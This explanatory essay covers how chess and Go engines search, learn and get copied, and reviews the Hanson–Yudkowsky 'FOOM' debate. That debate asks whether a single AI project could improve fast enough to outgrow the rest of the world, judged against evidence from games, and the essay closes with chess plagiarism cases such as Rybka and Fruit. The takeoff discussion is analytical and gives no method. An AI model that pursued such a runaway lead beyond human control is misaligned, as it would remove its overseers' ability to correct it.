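# Weights, data and algorithms in game-playing AI: which matters more, and which is harder to copy

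## What a game-playing program is made of, and what copying it can mean

A chess or Go program, or engine, chooses its moves using a search procedure, which works through possible continuations, and an evaluation function, which scores each position the search reaches. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, kept both parts but used neural networks to learn its evaluation function from data.

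A modern engine's strength therefore depends on its algorithms for searching and learning, its training data, the computing power (compute) its makers use, and its weights, which are the numbers that training sets inside a neural network. The component that contributes most to strength is not necessarily the hardest for a rival to copy. Games are convenient for studying both contribution and copying because playing strength has an agreed scale and programmers have borrowed from one another's engines for decades, often in public.

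### Search and evaluation in a small tree

Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions from White's side, here with numbers from one of Plaat's examples:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score after Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

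Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so White should choose the move whose lowest score is highest. That is B, worth 2. White can't get the 6 under move A because Black would choose a lower-scoring reply. The method is called minimax because it alternates between the maximum and the minimum.

Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work. Scoring B first shows that White can get at least 2. If the first reply the engine then tries at A leads to the score of 1, A cannot be worth more than 1, so the engine can skip the other two replies. The same goes for C, so the engine scores five positions instead of nine.

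On larger trees, pruning can avoid most of the work. If every turn offers ten moves, looking four turns ahead means 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means a million, as *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) points out. Plaat shows that for a tree w moves wide and d turns deep, where d is even, an engine must examine at least 2w^(d/2) − 1 end positions to settle the value. For the tree with a million end positions, that minimum is 1,999. With perfect pruning, an engine could search about twice as deep in the same time.

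Perfect pruning requires the engine to try the best moves first, but it cannot identify them in advance, so programmers supply heuristics, which are hand-written rules of thumb such as trying captures early. A traditional engine also uses heuristics to score positions. Its evaluation function is a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility, king safety and control of the centre. If an extra pawn counts 100 points and each extra legal move counts 4, a side with one more pawn and five more moves than its opponent scores 120.

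Real engines use many such rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists those in the 2016 version of Stockfish, an open-source engine that won that year's main computer championship. They include separate piece values for the middlegame and endgame, a "quiescence" search that plays out pending captures before scoring a position, several rules for abandoning unpromising branches, an opening book and endgame tables. Stockfish has since replaced the hand-written scoring with an efficiently updatable neural network, which is small and fast enough to use in alpha-beta search. According to Plaat, the teams behind Deep Blue and the checkers program Chinook spent years refining their heuristics. A rule written for one game may also not work in another. For example, a chess rule that values a queen at 900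 points is useless in checkers.

### Search guided by a network

Minimax worked poorly in Go. In 2006 Rémi Coulom described Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play instead of trying every move, and it did much better in Go. The later DeepMind programs guide the sampling with a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, as a first guess at which moves are worth exploring, and a value, which estimates the result of the game.

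Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out the procedure for AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. For each move in the tree the program stores the network's probability P, a visit count N, and the average value Q of the positions that the search has reached through that move. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

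Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N)

where c is a constant. When it arrives at a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program updates N and Q for every move along the path.

In an example with c set to 1, the search is choosing between two moves. The first has P = 0.6, eight visits and an average value of 0.10. The second has P = 0.4, one visit and an average value of 0.05. The formula gives the first move a score of 0.30 and the second 0.65, so the next simulation goes to the second. If that simulation returns a bad value, such as −0.55, the second move's average drops to −0.25 and its score to about 0.17, and the search returns to the first. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

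Alpha-beta search carries the single best or worst score up to the top of the tree, along with the largest evaluation error. Monte Carlo tree search averages scores instead, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggest tends to cancel out the network's errors. It also looks at far fewer positions. AlphaZero, the version of the program that plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, searched 60,000 positions a second in chess, against 60 million for Stockfish, according to the final account of the program, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018).

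### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero begins with the rules of the game and random weights. It then goes round the following loop.

1. The program plays against itself. At each move it runs 800 simulations and picks a move at random in proportion to the visit counts, with some added noise so that it also tries moves the network rates poorly.
2. It stores every position with two targets: the share of visits that the search gave to each move (π), and the final result of the game (z), which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
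3. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖². The first term is the error in the network's predicted result v. The second is large when the network's move probabilities p differ from the search's. The third discourages large weights.
4. The new weights go into the self-play program, and the next games begin.

The loop improves the network because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 20 per cent, and the search uses 480 of its 800 simulations on that move. The training target for the move is then 60 per cent. After the update, the network gives the sacrifice a higher probability, so the next search starts from better guesses.

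In chess this took about nine hours, 700,000 weight updates and 44 million games. Most of the hardware was used to make data. DeepMind used 5,000 of its first-generation AI chips to play the games and only 16 newer ones to adjust the weights.

In self-play, it is awkward to treat "data" and "algorithm" as separate ingredients. Neumann and Gros, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), measure the compute for self-play by multiplying the number of training steps, the simulations per move, the compute needed to run the network once, and the new positions required per step. All four are settings of the training method. Raising the number of simulations uses more compute and also changes the data, since a longer search yields better training targets.

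Unlike self-play games, human game records exist whether or not anyone trains a network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games from an online Go server. It predicted expert moves better, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting training. Since the two networks had the same design, the source of the data clearly mattered, though search and compute had produced the better data.

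### Elo ratings and two kinds of compute

Players and programmers measure strength on the Elo scale. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. For a lead of 200 points the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or 0.316, so E = 1/1.316 = 0.76. The stronger player should take about 76 points from 100 games, perhaps with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. (The 2017 AlphaZero preprint prints the formula with e in place of 10, which would make the same lead worth only 62 per cent. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives 75.)

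The formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. In the 2018 paper, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish. Its score of 57.45 per cent corresponds to a lead of only about 52 points, because frequent draws in high-level chess compress rating differences. Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents, so a rating from one list means little on another.

An engine's strength depends on the compute used in both training and play. Training compute is used once, to produce the weights. Playing compute is used to choose moves, and whoever runs the engine must supply it in every game. Deep Blue was an extreme case of relying on playing compute, with a hand-written evaluation and a search of some 200 million positions a second. AlphaZero needed thousands of chips to train and four to play.

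A program's strength depends heavily on both its trained weights and the search it runs during play. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing its first-choice move with no search, had a rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the same weights reached 5,185. To some extent, training compute and playing compute can also substitute for each other. Jones found this with AlphaZero-style programs that he trained on the board game Hex for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that in board games, ten times more training compute gives the same gain as fifteen times more playing compute. Jones was surprised that playing compute, which he had thought of as cheap, could substitute so easily. His explanation is that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the network for all positions.

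Anyone who obtains a program's weights gets the benefit of the compute used to train it, but must still own or rent the hardware that provides compute during play. To compare hardware with better methods in a common unit, some researchers use a compute multiplier, the factor by which a better method or dataset reduces the compute needed to reach a given strength.

### Four routes of copying

A rival can copy an engine in four ways, each with different requirements: taking the file, rebuilding the engine from a published description, training on its outputs, and moving one component into a different design.

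| Route | Access | Compute | Skill | Legal permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the code or weights | The file itself | Enough to play | Little | A licence or the owner's consent |
| Rebuilding from a description | A sufficiently complete paper | A full training run | High, especially where the paper is silent | Usually none for the ideas, patents aside |
| Training on outputs | The running engine, or a store of its games and evaluations | A training run, mostly without self-play | Moderate | Depends on the terms of use; the law is less settled |
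| Moving a component | Source code, or a clear account of the part | Mostly test games; sometimes retraining | High, since the part has to fit | A licence for copied code, usually none for an idea |

The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero has been involved in all four. It began in 2018 as an attempt to reproduce AlphaZero from DeepMind's papers. Its founders did not have 5,000 specialised chips, so they asked volunteers to run self-play games at home and upload them to a central server, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* describes. The code is licensed under the GPL version 3, which lets anyone copy and alter it but requires those who distribute a modified version to release their source. The weights are in a separate file, so a user can swap one network for another without changing the program.

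Rebuilding has become cheaper since then. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) trained a small chess network by self-play in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. A modest budget is therefore enough to run the self-play loop, though not necessarily to reach AlphaZero's strength.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Albert Silver's engine Deus X took this short cut, learning at first from high-quality games by other strong players instead of starting with random self-play. AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to generate games and 16 to learn from them, so a copier who gets good games from elsewhere can do without most of that hardware.

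A component taken from one system can make another much stronger. AlphaGo Zero's network used residual blocks, a design from image recognition. In an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and measures the effect, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained several networks on the same stored set of self-play games. The residual design gained more than 600 Elo over its predecessor. Search can also be added to a system trained without it. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained networks for 9×9 Go by another method, attached an off-the-shelf AlphaZero-style search at playing time, and found that strength rose with the number of simulations.

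A part that is strong in one engine can be weak in another. Before AlphaZero, chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than those that used alpha-beta, and alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with those that used faster, hand-written evaluation. It is also not always clear when borrowing parts makes an engine a copy. Deus X and another engine, Allie, shared Leela's code for running networks on Nvidia graphics cards. During an argument over a tournament's rules on clones, the Leela developer Alexander Lyashuk published diagrams showing which components each engine contained.

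### Why the biggest contribution may be the easiest to copy

Removing AlphaGo Zero's search lowers its rating by 2,130 Elo points, far more than the gap between AlphaGo Zero and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Yet a competent programmer can write a similar search from the published papers, since the selection rule fits on one line and the 2018 AlphaZero paper came with pseudocode. The weights, by contrast, took 40 days of training and 29 million self-play games, and a rival who has only the paper must train on a similar scale.

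The 2,130 points are what search adds to those particular weights, not a fixed share of the program's strength. If someone kept the search but replaced the weights with random numbers, the program would play more or less at random, as it did when training began, and the measured loss would be even larger. The losses measured by removing one part at a time can therefore add up to more than the program's total strength.

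The weights, too, vary in how hard they are to copy. Anyone with the file can duplicate them in seconds, and the Leela project gives its networks away. But DeepMind never released AlphaZero's weights, so Leela's volunteers had to play millions of games of their own.

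## Arguments and predictions: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and its reviewers

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely and called it "FOOM". The answer depended partly on how much of an AI's ability comes from its design and how easily other projects could copy a leader's gains. The two debated again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky wrote a long paper on the subject in 2013. They and their readers went on to draw some of their evidence from chess and Go, though games were not the main subject of the debate.

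Hanson divided a system into "architecture", meaning its most important and least modular features, and "content", meaning its many small, modular ones. In a chess engine, the search procedure and the learning algorithm are architecture, while heuristics and opening books are content. Weights don't fit the division neatly. They hold what a network has learned, which makes them content, but a programmer can't easily extract one piece of that learning and use it elsewhere.

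### Why Yudkowsky expected a leader's gains to stay local

Yudkowsky set out his case in December 2008. In outline it ran:

1. AI designs differ widely. Researchers at conferences on general AI proposed architectures so unlike one another that he could hardly imagine two of them exchanging what they knew.
2. What one system has learned is therefore of little use to another. A developer could get hold of raw examples, such as a database of chess games, but not the conclusions that another program had drawn from them.
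3. Improvements to code don't travel well either. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could adapt the change for a system that worked differently.
4. A leading system would therefore keep the benefit of its improvements and use it to make more, while its rivals fell further behind.

The conclusion relies on compounding. If one project improves by 10 per cent a month, its rival improves by 5 per cent, and neither can borrow from the other, the leader will be three times as capable as its rival after two years and sixteen times as capable after five. If the rival can copy each improvement soon after the leader makes it, the gap stays small.

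Yudkowsky expected that even two AIs running the same source code would have trouble sharing thoughts. If each saw an apple for the first time and formed its own concept of it, he argued, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. He also thought cheap computing would discourage translation, since developers could share the data and let each system learn for itself.

His chess example shows why data is easier to transfer between programs than learned content. A recorded game has the same meaning in every chess program because they all follow the same rules, but a weight in a neural network has meaning only in combination with that network's other weights.

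He made an exception for general algorithms, which one AI might sell to another, though he noted that few algorithms ever came into general use. He thought any AI able to understand and install such an algorithm could also do AI research, so rapid growth would already be possible by the time this trade began. Applied to present-day engines, this reasoning leaves out human programmers, who can read about a technique in one engine and write it into another.

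### Hanson's case for convergence and content

Hanson replied three days later that variety is normal in a young technology. Engineers once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes, then settled on the designs that now look obvious. He expected AI designs to converge too. Academics have little reason to make their systems compatible, but commercial developers do, and those who share standards can build on one another's work, so a loner who starts from scratch would rarely beat them.

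Hanson also doubted that architecture mattered as much as Yudkowsky thought. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would together multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought nowhere near enough for one small project to overtake the world. In the AI research he had seen, people kept rearranging a few old architectural ideas in systems that had too little content.

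Hanson's main example of content now looks weak. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand so that a program could reason from them. A 2023 review of the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, readily sides with Yudkowsky on this point, and by 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little information or have it in the wrong form. Hand-entered content has a better record in chess, where Deep Blue and the early versions of Stockfish relied on it.

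Whether AI designs converge and whether content matters most are separate questions, and a rival's prospects depend on both. If content matters most, no developer stays ahead for long when content moves freely between them, but a common design helps a rival much less when the owner keeps its content private. Hanson expected developers to share or sell what they had. DeepMind shared AlphaZero's design but not its weights.

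### What open-source chess changed in 2013

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper described two extremes. In the first, AI designs remain incompatible, the leading projects keep most of their research secret, and one of them pulls away from the rest. In the second, AIs trade content and code freely, and each gets most of its improvement from outside. He leaned towards the first, or local, outcome, mainly because he expected very large returns once AI began to improve AI.

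But he wrote that open-source chess programs had "undeniably led to faster progress", because they increased the sharing of algorithmic improvements. This, combined with Hanson's argument about convergence, persuaded him that the world of freely trading AIs was "not completely unthinkable".

This is a real concession on the transfer of code, though Yudkowsky gave no figure for how much faster progress had become. It is less relevant to learned content. The leading engines of 2013 used hand-written evaluation functions, so a programmer could find a rule for scoring passed pawns in the source code, understand it and write a version for another engine. Nobody can read a trained network in that way. If an engine's evaluation knowledge moves from written rules into weights, programmers can still share search techniques, but they need another way to share that knowledge.

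Yudkowsky's local outcome also included secrecy, a barrier separate from compatibility. If a project doesn't publish a technique, a rival who could easily use it may never hear of it. Open-source chess removed that barrier as well.

### AlphaGo Zero and human knowledge of Go

The debate revived in October 2017, when Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that DeepMind's new Go program supported his side. AlphaGo Zero used no human games or hand-made features, and its design was simpler than AlphaGo's, with one network instead of two. Yudkowsky wrote that DeepMind had "entirely discarded" the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries, and the program had become stronger.

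He begins his description by saying that AlphaGo Zero "uses 4 TPUs", Google's specialised AI chips. The program ran on those four chips when it played matches. During training it finished about eight games against itself every second, far more than one four-chip machine could play, so the figure is no guide to what a rival would have had to spend to produce the same weights.

Although DeepMind discarded human knowledge, the program's weights encoded a great deal about Go by the end of training. This content came from computation instead of centuries of human practice. The result is good evidence that human Go knowledge was dispensable, but weaker evidence that a good architecture can manage without much accumulated content of any kind.

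The post moved away from Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about copying. He wrote that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, it was because Google had chips that others couldn't buy, or because DeepMind was unusually skilled at using known ideas such as residual networks, or both. Neither explanation involves incompatible designs. Either would give a different kind of lead from the one in his original argument, because time and money can remove shortages of hardware and expertise. Outsiders should be able to catch up once they have rented enough chips and worked out the details that the papers left unclear.

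Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another in a long line of simple, general tools. Computers already sorted lists and fitted regression lines far better than people, and nobody had taken this as a sign that one project was about to outgrow the rest of the world. He argued that most software combines such tools in complicated ways, and that the details of these combinations matter more than the architecture. He had never suggested that researchers had found all the simple tools, so he thought the discovery of another was weak evidence about systems with a very wide range of abilities. A reader objected that DeepMind had improved its program by removing complicated detail, the opposite of what one would expect from Hanson's view.

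In this reply Hanson granted that "architecture can matter a lot" for specific simple tools, and a Go engine is such a tool. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed less about games than they seemed to. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether we can learn anything from Go about broader systems.

### Whether neural networks broke the trend in chess

If a new architecture matters a great deal, playing strength should jump when it arrives. In September 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this point with Yudkowsky, asking what Yudkowsky thought a graph of chess engine strength over time would look like and whether the switch to neural evaluation would be a noticeable jump.

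Yudkowsky tentatively guessed that the chess trend showed a small rise in slope for Deep Blue, then a levelling off, then a jump for DeepMind's programs. But he noted that DeepMind had aimed for generality in chess more than raw strength, and he couldn't remember anyone saying that the trend had broken upwards. Christiano cited a long-running rating list, but its last entry came from about the time of the first neural evaluations. He didn't know how large their effect was either, and he thought seeing it would take one more entry, from after programmers had refined the networks.

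Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo a year before DeepMind arrived. By DeepMind's ratings, its best program was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the old rate. It took about five, so Go was 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. Christiano then subtracted at least two years for faster hardware during play, and a further amount because ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate differences between strong programs. That left Go seven to nine years ahead, though he later added that his best guess was ten.

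He attributed this mostly to neglect. Few people had worked seriously on Go, so a well-funded team could make a large improvement at once. If he was right, the same method should produce a smaller jump in chess, where programmers had spent decades accumulating small gains. The size of a jump would then depend on both how good the new idea is and how much work others have already done, so one couldn't judge the value of an architecture from the graph alone.

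A jump also doesn't show how long the leader stays in front, which depends on how soon other programs reach the same strength.

### The 2023 review and the objections to it

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the debate up to 2013 and compares whose statements would have left a believer less surprised by later events. It favors Yudkowsky on Cyc and on whether AI would arrive before computer simulations of human brains, and Hanson on the importance of compute, the spread of improvements between projects and the exchange of content. It leaves the value of human knowledge undecided, because AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, while DeepMind's StarCraft program began from them and language models learn from human text.

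The case for Hanson on content is that AI developers did converge, first on neural networks and then largely on the transformer, the network design behind most language models. They routinely take a network trained for one purpose and use its internal representations for another. They can also merge two image generators by averaging their weights, provided both began as copies of the same trained network. This would be unlikely to work if the two networks stored their knowledge in different formats.

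Several commenters thought this was backwards. One thought it "approximately impossible" for two language models to exchange knowledge, except by training one on the other's outputs, and said that developers mostly retrained their systems from scratch. Another replied that weight averaging worked for language models too, if the networks shared their initial weights and early training. The first commenter answered that almost no pairs of large models met this condition.

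The review took Yudkowsky's "source code" to mean the transformer design, which anyone may use and improve. A commenter objected that it should be compared to the weights, because training searches a vast space of possible programs and the weights are the program it finds. An update that improves one network is close to useless in another, so improvements stay where they are made, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

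Under this reading, his separate points about learned content and code become one point for neural networks, because the weights hold both. This reading fits a trained Go network well, but it leaves out the improvements that people write in ordinary code, such as a better search or network design, which are what Hanson had in mind when he talked about shared standards. Each side can point to a part of an engine that behaves as it predicted.

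Another commenter noted that a small language model would run on a laptop even though training it had taken a large computer. A rival would therefore want the trained model's file, whatever one thinks about merging.

In an annual review of old forum posts, one reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concluded that a prediction may have been too vague to score if people still disagree about how it turned out after the evidence has come in. That criticism seems fair for "content" and "source code", which Hanson and Yudkowsky could stretch to cover either weights or designs.

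### What happens when someone averages two networks

The claim about merging is more precise and has a mathematical explanation. A network's hidden units, the intermediate numbers it calculates between input and output, have no natural order. A toy evaluation function might have two hidden units, one measuring extra material and the other measuring danger to the king, with the output 3 × material − 2 × danger. A second team could train a network that computes the same function but has the two units in the opposite order.

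Averaging the weights that are in the same place in each network gives two identical units, each of which measures half the material plus half the danger. The output weights are 3 and −2 in one network and −2 and 3 in the other, so both average to 0.5. In a position with no extra material and a danger of 4, each original network outputs −8, but the merged network outputs +2. Although the original networks give the same output for every position, the merged network counts danger as an advantage, just as it does material.

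Real networks have many more equivalent arrangements of their units. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the number as (n!)^L for a network with L hidden layers of n units each, which is about 13 trillion for just two layers of ten units. They report that simply averaging the weights of independently trained networks usually ruins performance, even when the networks were equally good.

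A shared starting point avoids most of the trouble, because further training tends to leave each unit doing roughly the job it had before. Song and Zheng give a bound for this. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, the loss of their average exceeds the average of their losses by at most

(K/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where K limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance between the networks cuts the worst possible damage to a quarter, and networks that started from the same weights usually end up much closer together than networks that didn't. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) restricts itself to models with a common base for this reason, noting that models from different bases need their units matched up first.

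Researchers have had some success with the matching. *A correlation-permutation approach for speech-music encoders model merging* (2025) reports merging transformers trained on different data with different objectives, after reordering their internal channels. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) instead looked for an ordering in which each network's weights respond as little as possible to the other network's activity. In the simplest case, the ordering pairs the active units of one network with the inactive units of the other. Adding the weights together then produces one network that carries out both calculations side by side.

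Ito and colleagues used this method to merge a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing. They also merged two classifiers, each trained on a different five of the ten classes in a set of small photographs. Earlier work had merged networks without any reordering, but only very wide ones, such as those with 8,192 units in each hidden layer.

The commenters were right about plain averaging, but it's too strong to say that separately trained networks can't be merged at all. The successes have limits that matter for an engine. Ito and colleagues worked with fairly small image networks, and both networks in a pair had the same architecture, which even Yudkowsky treated as the easier case. Their merged network also does little more than add up the outputs of the two original networks. Merging two chess networks this way would be rather like averaging their evaluations,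 and wouldn't let either network build on a concept that only the other had learned.

Merging matters most to someone who already has a good network and wants to add what a rival's network has learned. Someone who only wants to match the rival can replace their own network with a copy of the rival's. They can also use distillation, which works between networks of different designs because only the rules of the game have to be the same. Yudkowsky's apple argument doesn't apply to copying or distillation.

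### What games can test

Hanson's 2017 objection limits what evidence from games can settle. No result in chess will show whether one project could outgrow a whole economy. But games can test the narrower claims about strength and copying, because outsiders can measure an engine's strength and often find out what went into it.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view suggests | Hanson's view suggests | Evidence from games |
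|---|---|---|---|
| Do improvements in code spread between engines? | Seldom, because programs differ | Often, once designs converge | Which engines adopted others' ideas, and what they gained |
| Can learned knowledge reach a different design? | Poorly, so rivals learn again from data | Fairly easily | Engines trained on another engine's evaluations |
| How long does a leader stay ahead? | A long time, if gains compound | Not long | The time and compute outsiders needed to match AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero |
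| What adds most to strength? | Architecture | Content and hardware | Experiments that change one component, and old engines on new computers |
| Can a program do without human knowledge? | Yes, with the right architecture | Only in narrow tasks | Programs trained with and without human examples |

The first three questions are about copying and the last two are about importance, so the two sets of answers may support different conclusions. A single case can also support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. If outsiders matched AlphaZero within a couple of years by following DeepMind's papers and generating millions of their own games, Hanson would have been right that the lead wouldn't last. Yudkowsky would also have been right that rivals would find it easier to relearn everything than to import what another system had learned.

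## Case histories of copied chess code and heuristics

Fabien Letouzey's engine Fruit contributed much to the faster progress that Yudkowsky in 2013 credited to open-source chess. In mid-2005 Letouzey released the source code of Fruit 2.1 under the GPL, the licence that also keeps modified versions of Leela Chess Zero open. Fruit came second in that year's World Computer Chess Championship, and the release let any programmer read how such a strong engine searched and scored positions.

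That December, Vasik Rajlich released Rybka 1.0 Beta, a closed-source engine. It won a tournament in Paderborn the same month, finishing ahead of Fruit, and later won the world championships from 2007 to 2010. In March 2011, fourteen programmers, including Letouzey, complained to the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which runs the championship, that Rybka was derived from Fruit.

### The findings against Rybka

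In June 2011 the ICGA took away Rybka's titles and banned Rajlich for life. The offence was non-disclosure. Entrants had to name whoever wrote any game-playing code from which their own derived, and Rajlich had named nobody. *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, by van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, is the fullest account of the case, but it comes from one side, since its authors include the ICGA's president, David Levy, and the director of the tournaments in question.

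The investigators had no access to Rybka's source code, so they reverse-engineered the program file. They concluded that nearly all of Rybka 1.0 Beta's evaluation function came from Fruit, including its treatment of mobility, pawn weaknesses, rooks on open files and king safety.

Watkins (2011), in *Quantifying evaluation features*, put a number on the overlap. He listed the evaluation features of nine engines and gave each pair a mark from 0 to 1 for how closely they agreed on each feature. Fruit and Rybka, for example, both halve the score in endings with bishops on opposite colours if neither side is more than two pawns ahead, which earned a 1. Crafty, an older open-source engine, has a more complicated rule and got 0.5 against either of them. If two engines have Y and Z features and their marks add up to X, the overlap is

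2X / (Y + Z)

so engines with 20 and 30 features and marks totalling 10 would overlap by 40 per cent. Fruit and Rybka 1.0 Beta overlapped by 74.4 per cent. Other pairs averaged 31.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.6.

The gap is so large that small changes in the marking wouldn't remove it. But Watkins chose comparison engines that predated Fruit, so his average can't show how far other programmers had moved towards Fruit after its release. He also compared which features the engines evaluated and mostly ignored how many points they gave each one. He thought a copied list of features would still be a "large competitive advantage", because most authors try many features and reject a lot of them before settling on a list.

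The panel also found hundreds of lines of Crafty's code in an unreleased version of Rybka from late 2004, including leftover code that no longer did anything. This is stronger evidence of literal copying than the shared features are, but that version never won a competition.

### The defence and the 2015 ruling

Rajlich never denied having studied Fruit, and had said that he went through its source "forwards and backwards and took many things". In an email to Levy, reproduced in ChessBase's *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part four)*, he maintained that he had taken ideas and that Rybka's source code was original. He called the panel's evidence "horribly bogus". In the article, the computer scientist Søren Riis argued that the report made reconstructed code look more like Fruit than it was. Riis was a moderator on Rybka's forum, and ChessBase had sold Rybka.

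Critics also objected that Rajlich's rivals had judged him. The ICGA invited 34 panel members to vote, and the 16 who did all found a breach. Levy replied that at most three of the 16 were active competitors, and that the other 13 had reached the same view.

When the engine Strelka appeared in 2007, Rajlich called it a clone of Rybka 1.0 Beta. Letouzey had examined Strelka and described it as a complete rewrite of Fruit, like a translation, with some original changes. If both men were right, Rybka was itself close to Fruit, and this was one of the arguments against Rajlich. Letouzey saw no legal problem with Strelka, since its author had typed all the code himself, but he thought it took much more from Fruit than a couple of ideas.

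The ICGA's limit was roughly the same. Levy declined to say how many copied lines were too many, but he said that a clever line of code would probably pass unnoticed, while copying a whole procedure for evaluating pawns would be too much. Krzysztof Siewicz, a specialist in software licences whom van den Herik and colleagues consulted, thought that the copying the panel described broke the GPL. He added that the ICGA's rule was stricter than copyright law, which doesn't protect ideas.

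Rajlich and the programmer Chris Whittington took the case to the ethics commission of FIDE, the world chess federation. The commission did not overturn the disqualification because it considered the tournament rule a matter for the ICGA, according to passages forum members quoted in *FIDE Ethics Commission ruling on ICGA/Rybka complaint*. Chess for All Ages' *The Rybka - ICGA Ethics Judgement* (2015) reports that the commission did fault the ICGA for imposing the lifetime ban "in absence of a clear statutory basis" and without enough procedural safeguards. The commission warned the ICGA but did not decide whether Rajlich had copied Fruit.

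### What Fruit was worth to Rybka

Rybka's rating rose from about 2,064 to 2,919 in a little over a year. The panel found this baffling because established programs had gained at most 50 to 100 points a year. Rajlich's "wild guess" was that Rybka would have been 20 points weaker without Fruit.

The two figures are too far apart to be much help, and neither measures Fruit's contribution. The 855-point rise includes everything that Rajlich changed in that time, and he had an obvious interest in making his own guess low. An ablation would have settled the matter by replacing Rybka's evaluation function with a different one and measuring how much strength it lost over a few hundred games. Only Rajlich had the source code to do that properly.

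Whatever Rybka took from Fruit can't explain Rybka's lead over Fruit. Watkins found that Rajlich did very little work on the evaluation function for at least a year after the first release, and Rybka was already winning tournaments. The extra strength probably came from its search, which pruned very aggressively, or from its speed and better-chosen numbers. Borrowed code also didn't guarantee strength, since the version containing Crafty's code dates from about the time Rybka was rated near 2,064.

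### IPPOLIT, RobboLito and Houdini

Rajlich kept Rybka's source code private, but its methods got out. In May 2009 anonymous programmers released IPPOLIT, a strong open-source engine, and Rajlich said it was Rybka decompiled. Watkins compared the two engines and, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, found substantial differences but still thought it wholly plausible that IPPOLIT was a "reverse-engineered Rybka with many changes". The programmers have stayed anonymous, so nobody has been able to question them.

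RobboLito was a cleaned-up successor to IPPOLIT. The wiki's page on *RobboLito* describes the first version of Houdini, a closed-source engine by Robert Houdart, as apparently based on it. Other programmers then reverse-engineered Houdini. According to the wiki's page on *Houdini*, when someone estimated that reverse-engineering version 1.5 would take about six months, Richard Vida, who wrote the engine Critter, replied that it had taken him "barely one week". He said Houdart had made it very easy by starting from RobboLito, whose code Vida could already read.

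Vida's remark supports Hanson's argument about convergence. Once engines share a design, each further copy takes less work, because a programmer who understands one engine already understands most of the next. The remark also suggests that withholding source code protected a chess engine for months or a few years at most.

The material that others obtained from Rybka included tables for judging unequal exchanges of pieces and several rules for shortening the search, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Rybka*. Riis (2012), in *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part two)*, argued that most programs profited legally from Fruit, and later much more from the reverse-engineered Rybka. He was defending Rajlich, but his argument also implies that Rybka's lead consisted of things its rivals could use. In 2012 a ChessBase interviewer told Levy that amateurs with reverse-engineered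 programs had destroyed the commercial market. Levy disagreed and named eleven competent teams that were still working.

### How little it takes to copy a search heuristic

Late move reductions, one of the techniques that spread this way, need only a short description. Because an engine already tries the likeliest moves first, it can save time on the later ones:

1. Search the first three moves to the full depth.
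2. Search each later move two levels less deeply, unless it is a capture or a check.
3. If a shallower search gives a better score than the best so far, repeat it at full depth.

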